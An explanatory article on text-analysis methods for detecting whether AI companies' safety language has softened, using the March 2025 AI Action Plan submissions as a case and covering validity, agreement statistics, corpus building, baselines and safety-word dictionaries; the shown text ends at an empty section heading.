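# Detecting softened safety language in AI companies' policy statements: text-analysis methods and their validity

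## What counts as softened safety language

AI companies write a great deal about the dangers of their own products in mission statements, safety frameworks, consultation responses, testimony and blog posts. Critics often claim that the safety language in these documents has softened. In July 2026, for example, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The report found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments as their models grew more powerful. Text analysis is one way to test whether safety language has softened. An analyst states beforehand what would count as softening, measures it in documents from different dates or companies, and checks how often the measurement is wrong.

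A dispute from March 2025 makes a good test case. That January, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and ordered a new "AI Action Plan". In February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should contain, through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). The notice set a deadline of March 15 and a limit of 15 pages. The plan's stated purpose was to sustain America's "AI dominance" and spare the private sector burdensome requirements, though the notice's long list of possible topics included risks and "technical and safety standards". In April the office published more than 10,000 of the responses, according to the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025).

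Several AI companies released their answers early, and observers thought that safety had almost vanished from them. *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, reported that the word appeared once in OpenAI's submission, once in Google's and not at all in Meta's, though the text that OpenAI (2025) filed uses it three times. The column concluded that the companies had taken the hint from Vice President Vance, who had told a summit in Paris the month before that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". *What AI companies want from Trump*, in the newsletter Transformer, complained that OpenAI's five-page introduction never mentioned AI risks. That is a little too strong, since the introduction warns of the risk in building on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but it doesn't mention risks from OpenAI's own models.

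An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company was fitting its words to its audience. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Action Plan Responses* partly agreed, warning readers to treat the submissions as political documents, but added that OpenAI's submission might be closer to its private lobbying positions than its earlier public messaging was. There is little dispute that OpenAI chose different words, but people disagree about what the choice shows. A more careful word count would not settle that disagreement, because "softened" can mean at least four things.

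### Four meanings of softening

The complaint is often about salience, which is how much of a text is about a subject, usually measured as mentions per 1,000 words. Suppose a company shortens "Safety guides all our work, and we will test every model before release" to "We will test every model before release." (This pair and the three below are constructed.) The statement now mentions safety less, but the promise to test is unchanged. Platformer's complaint that a word had vanished was about salience. It also depended on a baseline, the text or set of texts against which an analyst measures a change, but the column didn't state one and gave no count for any earlier document.

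How often a policy statement uses the word "safety" can differ a good deal from how much it discusses the subject. Just Security, a law and policy site, sorted the submissions by theme and put material from both Anthropic and Google under "AI Security and Safety", including Anthropic's warnings about biological and cyber weapons. A search for the word "safety" would find little of this material.

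That gap comes from framing, the terms in which a writer presents a risk. If a company changes "Congress should require developers to test models for dangers to the public" to say "dangers to national security" instead, it is still asking for a law. Anthropic (2025) argued almost entirely in terms of national security in its submission. Platformer compared the tactic to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter, meaning that the safety proposals were still there. But a change of frame can also narrow what a rule would cover. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, raised privacy violations and discrimination as safety risks in the same consultation, and a test for national-security dangers would probably miss both.

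Framing also varies between companies' own statements and those made by industry bodies that represent them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, answered the same request with a section on "the science of AI security and safety". Member companies that hardly used the word "safety" in their own responses let the Forum use it for them.

Critics of OpenAI were mostly worried about its stance, meaning whether a text supports, opposes or takes no side on a stated proposition. Changing one verb can change the stance. "Congress should require safety tests before release" and "Congress should encourage safety tests before release" each mention safety once and use the same frame, but only the first asks for a legal requirement. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that OpenAI had loudly called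 for AI legislation a year or two earlier but now wanted a narrow voluntary framework that would override state laws. OpenAI's phrase was a "purely voluntary and optional basis".

Anthropic took a different position on the proposition "developers should be required to test their models". It wrote that if evidence shows that AI systems pose critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks". That sentence conditionally supports a mandate without using the word "safety", so the national-security framing did not mean that Anthropic had dropped its support for rules. OpenAI's position takes more judgment to classify. It asked outright for protection from state rules on frontier models (the most capable ones), but it never wrote that it opposed mandatory federal testing. Transformer inferred that opposition from OpenAI's repeated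 stress on "voluntary". The inference is reasonable, but an analyst should still record it as an inference.

The last meaning concerns a company's own conduct. A commitment is a statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, and its obligation strength is its place on the scale from "must" and "will" through "should" to "may". If a company changes "We will withhold any model that fails its safety tests" to "We may withhold any model that fails its safety tests", it is no longer committed to withholding those models.

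Commitments can also move in the opposite direction from public rhetoric. Later in 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed its safety chapter, while Meta refused. *The Week in AI Governance* described the signings as a considerable strengthening of the companies' commitments, with an enforcement mechanism. The tone of the March submissions had not suggested this would happen.

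Softening means a change in a text that lowers the attention given to safety, weakens support for safety rules, or loosens a commitment. A claim of softening is more useful when it is clear which change is meant. A new framing counts only if it brings one of these changes, as when "national security" narrows the set of risks that a company promises to test for. The definition does not depend on motive, so OpenAI's text would still have softened even if Roon is right about why the company wrote it that way.

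### What each kind of document can bind a company to

How much a change matters depends on genre, the kind of document in which it occurs.

A mission statement gives a company's purpose in a sentence or two. It can affect what directors owe and to whom if it is in the company's founding legal documents, but not if it is only in an "about us" paragraph. OpenAI closed its submission with an "about us" paragraph that gave its mission as ensuring "that as AI advances, it benefits everyone". Gretchen Krueger, a former employee, objected that this redefined the mission, which in its familiar version refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most work) and all of humanity. The new wording is good evidence of how OpenAI wished to describe itself to the White House, but it did not amend the company's founding documents.

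Most of the commitments appear in safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for, what level of capability triggers action, and what the company will then do. The company can usually rewrite its framework, unless a law or a signed code holds it to the text. Precise wording does not guarantee a strong commitment either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI's framework with quantitative thresholds but noted that xAI had not specified how crossing one would lead to any protective measure.

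A consultation response consists mostly of requests to government and contains almost no promises. Under the February 2025 notice, responses were voluntary and could not be treated as offers that could form a binding contract. They are therefore strong evidence of a company's stance but weak evidence of its commitments. Responses also had a page limit, and OpenAI's runs to exactly 15 numbered pages. Each paragraph on power lines or copyright left less room for other topics, so low salience of safety there may partly reflect a crowded agenda.

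Witnesses can be penalized for knowingly making false statements of fact to a legislature, but telling senators that Congress should regulate AI does not commit the company to support any particular bill. Legislators also choose many of the topics, so word counts from testimony are hard to compare with those from a document whose topics the company chose itself.

Blog posts can contain anything, including real promises, and a company can edit or replace them at will. Their wording also differs from that of formal documents issued at the same time. In its post about the submission, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI systems "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027, but in the submission itself it wrote more cautiously that they "could emerge" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. OpenAI was bolder in its submission, which refers to the freedom to benefit from "AGI", than in the post that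 OpenAI (2025) published the same day, which refers to "AI as it advances". Someone who compared a post from one year with a submission from the next could easily mistake such a difference for a change of mind.

### From concept to score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, give political scientists' standard account of how to get from a disputed word to a number. They distinguish four levels. The first is the background concept, which covers all the meanings people attach to a term. For "softened", these include all those described above. The analyst picks one meaning and defines it, which gives a systematized concept, such as lower salience of safety. The analyst then chooses an observable indicator, such as how often words from a fixed list occur per 1,000 words. Applying the indicator to a document produces a score. A measurement is valid to the extent that the scores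 capture the ideas in the concept.

Problems can arise at every step, and Adcock and Collier insist on separating disputes about concepts from problems of measurement. A search of the document can settle whether OpenAI used "safety" once or three times, which is a measurement problem. Whether an answer tailored to its audience should count as softening is a dispute about the concept. Much of the argument in March 2025 was about the concept, but people argued it with evidence suited to measurement problems.

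Automated scoring takes little effort, which makes it both attractive and risky. *Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart, 2013), a guide to automated analysis of political texts, argues that such methods cannot replace careful thought and close reading, and that analysts must validate them afresh for each problem. A word list that works on news reports may fail on regulatory filings. A classifier that did well on texts from 2023 may fail on texts from 2025, when companies have moved to the vocabulary of national security. This matters because a claim of softening requires comparing earlier texts with later ones.

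### Measuring the errors

To validate a method, people first label a sample of passages using a codebook, the written rules for assigning passages to categories. The analyst then runs the method on the same passages and compares its results with these human reference labels.

Take 100 invented sentences from company documents and ask of each whether it supports mandatory testing. The trained readers answer yes for 20. An automated method answers yes for 25, with these results:

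| | Readers: yes | Readers: no |
|---|---|---|
| Method: yes | 15 | 10 |
| Method: no | 5 | 70 |

Precision is the share of the cases flagged by the method that are correct, 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of true cases that the method flags, 15 of 20, or 0.75. A method that flags only clear cases tends to have higher precision but lower recall, so judging a method requires both figures.

The method and the readers agree on 85 sentences, but a method that always answered no would agree with the readers on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and it would be zero for the method that always answered no. It is calculated by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. If the method and the readers answered at random but kept their own proportions of yes and no, both would answer yes in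 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of cases and both would answer no in 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, for a chance agreement of 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Here that is 1 − 0.15/0.35, again about 0.57. The two figures are nearly equal when two coders assign yes-or-no labels. Alpha is more useful when there are several coders, when some labels are missing, or when the categories have an order. Obligation strength has an order, so alpha can count confusing "must" with "will" as a smaller error than confusing "must" with "may". Krippendorff advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80 and drawing tentative conclusions down to about 0.67, so 0.57 is too low for either. Analysts should run the same check between the human readers first, because if trained people cannot agree on what a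 sentence supports, there is no settled answer to compare a machine's labels with.

Errors are especially harmful when a method's error rate changes over time. Suppose an old and a new set of documents each contain 20 sentences in favour of mandatory testing, but the method's recall falls from 0.75 on the old set to 0.50 on the new one because companies have changed their vocabulary. The method will find 15 of these sentences in the old set and 10 in the new. Ignoring false alarms, support will appear to have dropped by a third, even though the number of supporting sentences is the same.

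Good agreement does not establish construct validity, which is whether the score reflects the concept rather than something correlated with it. *Scale reliability and validity*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds light, so its readings are consistent but wrong. A computer's count of the word "safety" can likewise be free of errors and still be a poor measure of the concept. One of OpenAI's three uses is in the name of the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Another is in a request that the United States encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies", which few critics would accept as a sign of concern about dangerous models. Anthropic's sentence in favour of required testing scores zero because it does not contain the word.

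Adcock and Collier describe several ways to look for such failures. An analyst can check whether the indicator covers every part of the concept, whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept and differs from measures of other concepts, and whether it relates to other facts as theory predicts. For instance, if a supposed measure of stance rises and falls with how often the word "safety" appears, it is probably measuring salience.

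In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present a ready-made tool that scores how strongly an AI policy emphasises each of five objectives, with "safety & security" and "national security" scored separately. They state that it does not measure whether a policy is effective or desirable. Its scores could help measure salience, and perhaps framing, but they could not show that a company had turned against a rule.

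Each meaning of softening therefore needs its own method. In the table, a dictionary is a fixed list of words and phrases that an analyst counts as signs of a concept. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or passage. Words or passages used in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together.

| Meaning | Question about the text | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Lower salience | How much of it is about safety? | Dictionary counts per 1,000 words, with hits read in context |
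| Different framing | In what terms does the company present the risk? | Comparison of embeddings, with close reading of the passages |
| Changed stance | Does it support, oppose or take no side on a stated proposition? | Classification under a codebook, by people or by a language model checked against human reference labels |
| Weaker commitment | What does the company bind itself to do, and how firmly? | Clause-by-clause comparison of versions, with a code for obligation strength |

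## Building the corpus and choosing a baseline

Every method in that table compares texts with other texts, so the result depends on which texts the analyst collected, known as the corpus. Gaps in the corpus are easy to miss later because a word counter still produces a number when half the relevant documents are missing.

### Listing the documents

The analyst starts by listing every document that belongs in the corpus, using primary sources: company websites, legislative hearing records, and government agency dockets (the public files for proposed rules or requests for comments). News coverage is a poor guide to which documents exist because reporters link to the ones that struck them. Similarly, collecting only the passages that critics quoted in March 2025 would limit the corpus to language those critics found soft.

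The list of documents needs a written rule about what counts as a company's statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes essays on a personal website. In one of them, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. An analyst who collected documents only from Anthropic's site would miss the essay.

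A company can also state the same position in two documents. For example, OpenAI published a web post about its AI Action Plan proposals that links to the full submission. Treating the two as independent documents would count OpenAI's views twice, so the document list should record that they belong together.

A corpus selected by a company's own tags, for example everything it has tagged "safety", would depend on how the company files its old articles today. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined both the tags and the texts of OpenAI's writing about ethics and safety between December 2015 and July 2025. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used a form of the word "ethic" in the body. OpenAI had also changed its tags over time. A 2023 article called "Planning for AGI and beyond" first carried the tag "Safety & Alignment"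 and later only "Safety". Wilfley and colleagues avoided relying on tags by collecting all 424 publicly available articles in the site's News and Research sections.

### Saving originals and recovering old versions

For each document on the list, the analyst saves the original file with its web address, publication date, retrieval date and hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the hash, so a second analyst can use it to confirm that both are working from the same file. It helps to hash the extracted text as well, because many web pages contain code that changes at every visit, which can give two copies with identical wording different hashes.

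Some publication dates have to be inferred. Amodei's essay is dated only "September 2026". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical response published on Thursday, September 17, wrote that the essay had appeared "over the weekend", which means September 12 or 13. The record should give that range and the evidence for it. The exact day hardly matters in a series with one point per year, but it does matter for determining whether Anthropic or OpenAI moved first that month.

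Some pages never have a final version. OpenAI, for example, warns in the public policy agenda on its site that its priorities will continue to evolve. The analyst should treat each saved copy of such a page as a separate version with its own retrieval date.

Companies also replace or withdraw documents. Analysts usually look for the old text in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of past web pages, but it only has copies from the days the page was saved. Suppose the copy from March 3 has the old wording and the next copy, from March 21, has the new. The edit happened sometime in those 18 days, and if there were two edits, the analyst will see only their combined effect.

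Wilfley and colleagues used the Wayback Machine for spot checks, and they describe their corpus as a snapshot rather than a complete archive. Its articles from 2016 are the ones OpenAI still displayed in 2025, in their 2025 wording. If a company had deleted its strongest old promises about safety, a later fall in safety language would look smaller than it was, whereas deleting old product announcements that never mentioned safety would make the fall look larger. Without archived copies, an analyst can't tell whether either happened.

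Two public archives specialize in company policies. Open Terms Archive's generative AI collection covers 141 sets of terms from 48 services. Its software checked them twice a day, so researchers can date most edits to within about half a day. Tracking ran from September 26, 2023 to December 1, 2025, so later versions must come from another source. Harvard's Transparency Hub, which the Applied Social Media Lab (2026) announced on March 11, 2026, holds over 20,000 documents from more than 300 companies and lets users compare versions over time. It collects terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines.

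These archives are useful for studying what a company lets people do with its models, but much less useful for studying safety frameworks, consultation responses or testimony, the documents that critics of softening usually cite. An analyst who wants a reliable history of a safety framework will probably have to start saving copies before anyone complains about it.

### Cleaning the text

Most documents contain some boilerplate, meaning standard text that contains little information about the author's views. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence that people submit when US agencies ask for comments on AI. Before measuring the length of each comment, they removed reference lists, docket titles, disclosure statements, signature blocks and any questions copied from the agency's notice.

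Questions copied into a response can badly distort a count of safety terms. If an agency asked "What safety standards should apply to safety-critical systems?" and a company pasted the question above a 300-word answer about tax credits, a program would count two mentions of safety in the company's response, even though both came from the agency's question.

Cleaning rules that suit topic counting can delete text that matters when analyzing safety commitments. Wilfley and colleagues studied which subjects OpenAI wrote about, so they removed footnotes from web articles and deleted all digits and "stopwords", the common words that reveal little about a text's topic. These steps are normal for counting topics, but a footnote in a safety framework may contain the exception to a promise, and a digit may be part of the threshold at which the promise applies. Standard stopword lists also tend to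 include "should", "will" and "not", so removing stopwords could make "we will not deploy" identical to "we will deploy". The analyst should keep the original beside each cleaned copy and apply the same rules to the older and newer texts.

The list should also have a row for every document the analyst knows exists but couldn't obtain, with the reason. Tran and colleagues knew of 146 comments that agencies had not posted, and requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Someone without time to do that could at least report that 146 comments were missing and which dockets they came from. If most of the missing documents come from one company or one year, their absence may create the appearance of a change in language.

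### How filtering changes the population

Tran and colleagues describe each step of their selection. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices, for eight terms such as "Frontier Model" and "Large Language Model", and got 208 results. They then read the notices and kept those that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance, which left 40 dockets from 10 agencies. The corpus therefore leaves out requests for comment that an agency dropped after receiving answers.

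The 40 dockets drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages. They also removed unreadable files, supplementary attachments and copies from mass letter-writing campaigns, which by subtraction came to 582. The final corpus has 2,664 comments, about 19% of the original total.

The filter also changed who was in the corpus. Individuals had written 8,327 of the short comments, so at least 61% of everything collected came from them. Businesses are the largest group in the final corpus, with 709.

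Excluding very short and near-duplicate comments was sensible for a study of evidence, since earlier research had found that very short comments rarely contain any. In a study of softened safety language, the same choice could determine the result. Tran and colleagues reproduce two near-duplicate letters, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from the owner of a small animation business, both about copyright and lost work. With thousands of letters like these in the baseline, the average comment would hardly mention safety, and a company that used the word twice would look unusually concerned. Without them, the company's response would be compared with longer documents from universities, trade associations and advocacy groups, and might look indifferent. "Other respondents" is therefore too vague a baseline unless the analyst specifies which of these populations it means.

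The study's rule for removing near-duplicates would seriously damage a corpus of policy statements if copied unchanged. The researchers scored every pair of comments in a docket by how many characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other. They flagged pairs with a similarity above 0.90 and confirmed by hand that the differences were trivial. Two successive versions of a safety framework could easily score above 0.90 even if the company had changed "will" to "may" in its most important sentence. The rule would remove one of the versions, so the analysis would miss the change.

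The same company may also appear under several names. Tran and colleagues had to merge Google LLC, Google Inc. and subsidiaries such as DeepMind before they could compare organizations. They used a language model to assign organizations to industries, which it did correctly for 84% of a validation set of 100, and kept only its high-confidence answers. With a handful of AI companies, this is easier to do by hand.

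### Choosing what to compare with

Once the corpus exists, the analyst has at least four possible baselines.

A company's own earlier texts are the baseline that best fits the ordinary meaning of "softened", because softening is a change over time. The ideal earlier text has the same genre and audience as the later one. For OpenAI's March 2025 submission, the company's earlier Economic Blueprint is a good candidate, because OpenAI's post about the submission describes its proposals as derived from the Blueprint or, in the case of copyright, as updates to it. Comparing the two would show what OpenAI added or dropped. Comparing the submission with a chief executive's Senate testimony would mix any change of position with a change of genre. Even a well-matched earlier text can't show whether the company did anything unusual, since a new administration may have led every company to write differently.

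Comparing a company with peers writing at the same date helps control for political pressure, since all of them were under the same pressure. But a company that has always written less about safety than its rivals will look soft by this comparison even if it has changed nothing. The analyst also has to decide whether industry bodies count as peers. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources at about 3.3 times the rate of individual businesses, after adjusting for comment length, and they suggest that firms and the associations that represent them divide the work. If AI companies do something similar and leave some of the safety discussion to the Frontier Model Forum, their own filings will understate their contribution to it.

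A broader comparison group is everyone who answered the same request, because they all had the same prompt, deadline and page limit. Tran and colleagues built this idea into their statistical models by letting each docket have its own typical level of citation, so that a business isn't penalized for answering a request that drew few citations from anybody. One weakness is that respondents have very different interests. A civil liberties group and a chip manufacturer would write different answers in any year. Another is that responses to a single request all come from the same period, so they could show that OpenAI mentioned safety less than universities did, but not that it mentioned safety less than it used to.

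The wording of the notice a company is answering can also serve as a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency's 2023 notice mentions safety 10 times per 1,000 words and a company's answer mentions it 8 times. In 2025, a new notice and the company's new answer both mention it twice per 1,000 words. The company's rate has fallen by three quarters, but the notice's rate has fallen even more, so the answer may simply be following the notice. This would support Roon's explanation that OpenAI was fitting its words to its audience. It wouldn't fully excuse a company for leaving safety out, because the February 2025 notice listed risks and safety standards among the topics respondents could address.

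### Comparing the company's change with its peers' change

An analyst can compare the change in a company's safety language with the change in its peers' over the same period. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. The table shows invented rates of safety mentions per 1,000 words.

| | Before | After | Change | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 6 | 2 | −4 | 0.33 |
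| Peers (average) | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0.60 |

The company's rate fell by 4 mentions per 1,000 words and its peers' rate fell by 2, so the company's excess fall was 2 mentions per 1,000 words. Proportionally, the company kept 2/6 (0.33) of its original rate, while its peers kept 3/5 (0.60) of theirs. Dividing 0.33 by 0.60 gives about 0.56, so the company's final rate was about 44% lower than it would have been if it had fallen in proportion to its peers' rate.

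The calculations use different guesses about what the company would have written if nothing specific to it had changed. Subtraction assumes it would have lost as many mentions per 1,000 words as its peers, ending at 6 − 2 = 4. The ratio assumes it would have lost the same proportion, ending at 6 × 0.60 = 3.6. The company actually ended at 2, well below both.

Comparing a company with its peers by subtraction can give a different result from comparing them by ratio. If a company's rate of mentions falls from 10 to 6 while its peers' rate falls from 4 to 1, the company has lost more mentions (4 against 3) but kept a larger share of its original rate (60% against 25%). It has softened more than its peers by subtraction but less by ratio. An analyst who chose the calculation after seeing the numbers could report whichever result they liked, so it is better to choose in advance. Earlier data can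 help, because subtraction is more credible if the company and its peers used to rise and fall by similar amounts, and the ratio is more credible if they moved by similar percentages. With only one earlier date, the analyst can't check this.

Both calculations can fail when rates are low. For a company that started at 1 mention per 1,000 words, subtracting the peers' fall of 2 predicts an impossible rate of −1. If the company started at zero, the ratio is undefined. Short documents also make the rates unstable. In a 2,000-word text, a rate of 2 means four mentions, and a fifth raises it to 2.5.

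A more serious limitation is that this method removes any change the company and its peers share. The peers in the table also became less attentive to safety, so subtracting their fall shows only whether the company softened more than they did, which may not be the relevant question. Platformer complained in March 2025 that the companies had all taken the same hint from the vice president. Using those companies as each other's baseline would subtract most of the change it was complaining about. To test that claim, an analyst would have to report each company's own fall, ideally next to the change among respondents from outside the industry.

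### Genre, audience and length

Wilfley and colleagues separated the texts that OpenAI wrote for the general public from those it wrote for researchers. They found a form of "ethic" (such as "ethics" or "unethical") in 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) and 31 of the 180 research publications (17.2%). Of these publications, 137 came from arXiv, a public repository of research papers, and 26 of those contained the word. The other 43 came from OpenAI's site, and 5 of those contained it.

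The researchers attribute the gap mainly to audience, since academic readers expect some reference to ethics. They also point to co-authorship. Of the publications on OpenAI's website that use the word, OpenAI wrote 13 with outside partners, including two of the three that use it most. Co-authorship seems to me a plausible partial explanation, and it matters for tracking softening. If OpenAI published fewer papers with academics from one year to the next, the word would become rarer in its output even if its own staff wrote exactly as before.

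Length could also explain the gap. A longer document is more likely to contain any given word at least once, and research papers are usually several times longer than blog posts. If a word appears at random, at an average of *r* times per 1,000 words, the chance that a document of *L* thousand words contains it is 1 − e^(−*rL*). At a rate of 0.04, a 1,000-word article has a 3.9% chance of containing the word and a 5,000-word paper has an 18.1% chance. These figures are very close to the real ones, 3.8% and 17.2%, although the rate of use is the same in both documents. Length alone would account for the whole gap if the publications were about 4.9 times as long as the web articles. The formula is only a rough guide, because real words cluster more than it allows, but it shows that the percentages can't separate the effect of genre from that of length.

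Counting mentions per 1,000 words is the standard way to correct for document length, and it removes most, but perhaps not all, of the effect. In Tran and colleagues' data, a comment twice as long as another had about 2.4 times as many citations, so its rate per 1,000 words was about 20% higher. Safety words may not follow the same pattern as citations, but an analyst can check by plotting their rate against document length before comparing groups.

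The 454 documents in Wilfley and colleagues' corpus are the wrong denominator for calculating the share of documents that contain a form of "ethic". The corpus combines 424 web articles, which were included whether or not they used the word, with 30 publications chosen because they did. (One more publication that used it was left out because OpenAI's site did not make it available.) The share is only meaningful with all 180 publications in the denominator, which is how the researchers calculated it.

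Mixing genres can also create a false trend. Suppose a company's blog posts always mention safety 8 times per 1,000 words and its consultation responses always mention it twice. In the first year, blog posts make up 80% of the company's words, so the overall rate is 6.8. In the second year, the company answers many more consultations, blog posts fall to 40% of its words, and the overall rate drops to 4.4. The rate falls by 35% even though the company hasn't changed how it writes either kind of document. The simplest protection is to compare each genre only with itself and report the results separately.

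### Choosing the time window

The start and end dates of a series can matter as much as anything in between. Axios (2025) reported on March 13, 2025, based partly on an interview with OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, that top AI companies had stopped "begging for regulation" and now talked about growth and beating China. An analyst whose series ran from 2023 to mid-2025 would have good reason to agree, at least about OpenAI, whose March submission asked for a "purely voluntary" arrangement.

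Extending the series by about a year changes the picture. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, 2026, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements, based on what models can do, before it adjourned. He called for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop. He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, some of which he acknowledged the company had not endorsed in the past. A few days later, in the essay that Karpf's response helps to date, Amodei asked companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and then coordinating between democratic and authoritarian governments.

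A series ending in mid-2025 would show OpenAI's support for legal safety requirements on developers weakening, while one ending in September 2026 would show it weakening and then returning, even if every document were coded accurately. The study by Wilfley and colleagues ends in July 2025, so it can't show the return. Its 2025 figures also cover only part of the year, which makes raw counts for that year look low.

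Adding a single late document isn't enough either, because the change looks sudden when an analyst compares only the March 2025 submission and the September 2026 post. The shift may have been gradual, since Lehane's post lists laws that OpenAI had already supported, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the company's policy agenda backs them too. An analyst would need dated copies of the documents in between to find out.

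The best protection is to fix the start and end dates before looking at the results, then repeat the analysis with other reasonable dates and report whether the answer changes. No end date will stay current for long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own development, and to control the pace of frontier AI more generally. His first essay had already called on governments to require embedded evaluators, but a series that stopped at the end of September would miss this fuller proposal.

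## Counting safety words

The simplest way to measure how much a document is about safety is to count the words that refer to safety, though it is hard to decide which words to count.

Finance researchers ran into this problem when many of them scored the tone of company reports with the negative words in a Harvard dictionary developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested the list on 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They found that 73.8% of its hits came from words that are not usually negative in finance. These included "tax", "cost", "liability" and "vice", which often appeared only as part of "vice-president".

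Counting "tax" as a negative word mostly adds noise, which makes real differences harder to see, because the word appears in the great majority of annual reports. Counting "mine" and "cancer" is worse, because they tend to appear in the reports of particular industries. An analyst using the Harvard list could conclude that pessimistic companies behave differently when in fact mining companies do. Loughran and McDonald built a replacement list of 2,337 words from the reports themselves, including "restated" and "misstatement", which the Harvard list lacked. The share of words from the new list in a report had a clear relationship with the company's stock return around the filing date, while the share of Harvard words did not.

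A safety dictionary that includes forms of "align" can make similar errors in AI policy statements. The word seems to belong there because "alignment" in AI research means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. But OpenAI's March 2025 submission uses forms of "align" five times, in phrases such as "CCP-aligned AI infrastructure", and never in the research sense. Anthropic's only use is about countries aligning their export controls with those of the United States.

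### Building the dictionary and fixing the rules

An analyst can avoid many of these errors by building the dictionary from the documents in the corpus. The analyst reads a sample of passages from every company and period and lists each expression that refers to dangers from AI, such as "safety", "misuse", "safeguards" or "biological weapons". The sample must include the newest documents, or the list will miss recently adopted vocabulary. The analyst then freezes the list and applies it to every document.

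The dictionary also needs written rules for the following cases:

- **Stems.** A search for words beginning with "safe" finds "safety" and "safely", but also "safeguard". Wilfley and colleagues, who studied OpenAI's website, grouped "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one concept. Even that narrower group picks up OpenAI's remark about governments using AI to keep their people "safe, prosperous, and free".
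- **Phrases.** The program should match the longest expression first, so that "national security" counts as one term and not as a use of "security". Otherwise the "Social Security Administration", which Anthropic mentions as a place to reduce backlogs, counts as a reference to security.
- **Names.** The article on OpenAI's site with the most uses of "ethics", according to Wilfley and colleagues, announced the hiring of a compliance officer. The word appeared there only in the title of his old job at Uber. It is best to count names separately instead of deleting them, because a name can carry a real request. Anthropic asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which is plainly a statement about safety.
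- **Negation.** "We oppose mandatory safety tests" is still about safety, so it counts toward salience. A count of supportive words would need a different rule. Loughran and McDonald note that companies often phrase bad news with a negated positive word, as in "did not benefit", but rarely phrase good news as "not downgraded".
- **Parts of the file.** Anthropic's submission has a web address containing "Safety" in a footnote. Its PDF also has a navigation outline that repeats the headings, and a program that extracts the outline with the text will count "security" three extra times.

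Next, the analyst reads the hits in context. In a short document, the analyst can read them all. In a large corpus, a random sample of perhaps 200 is enough to estimate precision, the share of hits that concern the safety of AI systems. If 160 of the 200 do, precision is 0.80, and the analyst can multiply the total number of hits by 0.80 to estimate how many are relevant. The analyst should sample each period separately because precision may change over time. The analyst also needs to read some passages without hits to find references that the dictionary missed.

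### The March 2025 submissions

Published counts of "safety" in the March 2025 submissions differ. Platformer counted one use each for OpenAI and Google and none for Meta, and reported that Anthropic's text used the word only in relation to the AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Safety wrote that OpenAI had "entirely avoided the term". In a direct check of the texts filed by OpenAI and Anthropic, excluding web addresses, the counts vary with the counting rule.

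| Counting rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| "safety" anywhere | 3 | 3 |
| "safety" outside names and titles | 2 | 0 |
| "AI safety" as a phrase | 1 | 3 |
| "AI safety" outside names and titles | 0 | 0 |
| "safe", "safety" and "safely" | 6 | 3 |
| any word beginning with "safe" | 8 | 5 |

The Center for AI Safety's claim is true if "the term" means the phrase "AI safety" and names are excluded. OpenAI used that phrase only when it suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Its other two uses of "safety" are in one bullet point about standards bodies and foreign regulators.

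Platformer did not publish its counting rule. A search for "AI safety" would have found one use in OpenAI's text, and leaving out the institute's name and counting bullet points instead of words would also have given a count of one. Platformer may also have missed two uses. Its description of Anthropic's submission is right for the main text, where both uses are in the names of government institutes, but a footnote cites the *International AI Safety Report*.

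The counting rule can reverse a comparison between the companies, so the analyst should fix it in advance. Outside names and titles, OpenAI used "safety" twice and Anthropic never did. If the analyst counts the phrase "AI safety" instead, Anthropic leads by three to one. Neither result helps much in deciding which company was more concerned about dangerous models.

### Rates and intervals

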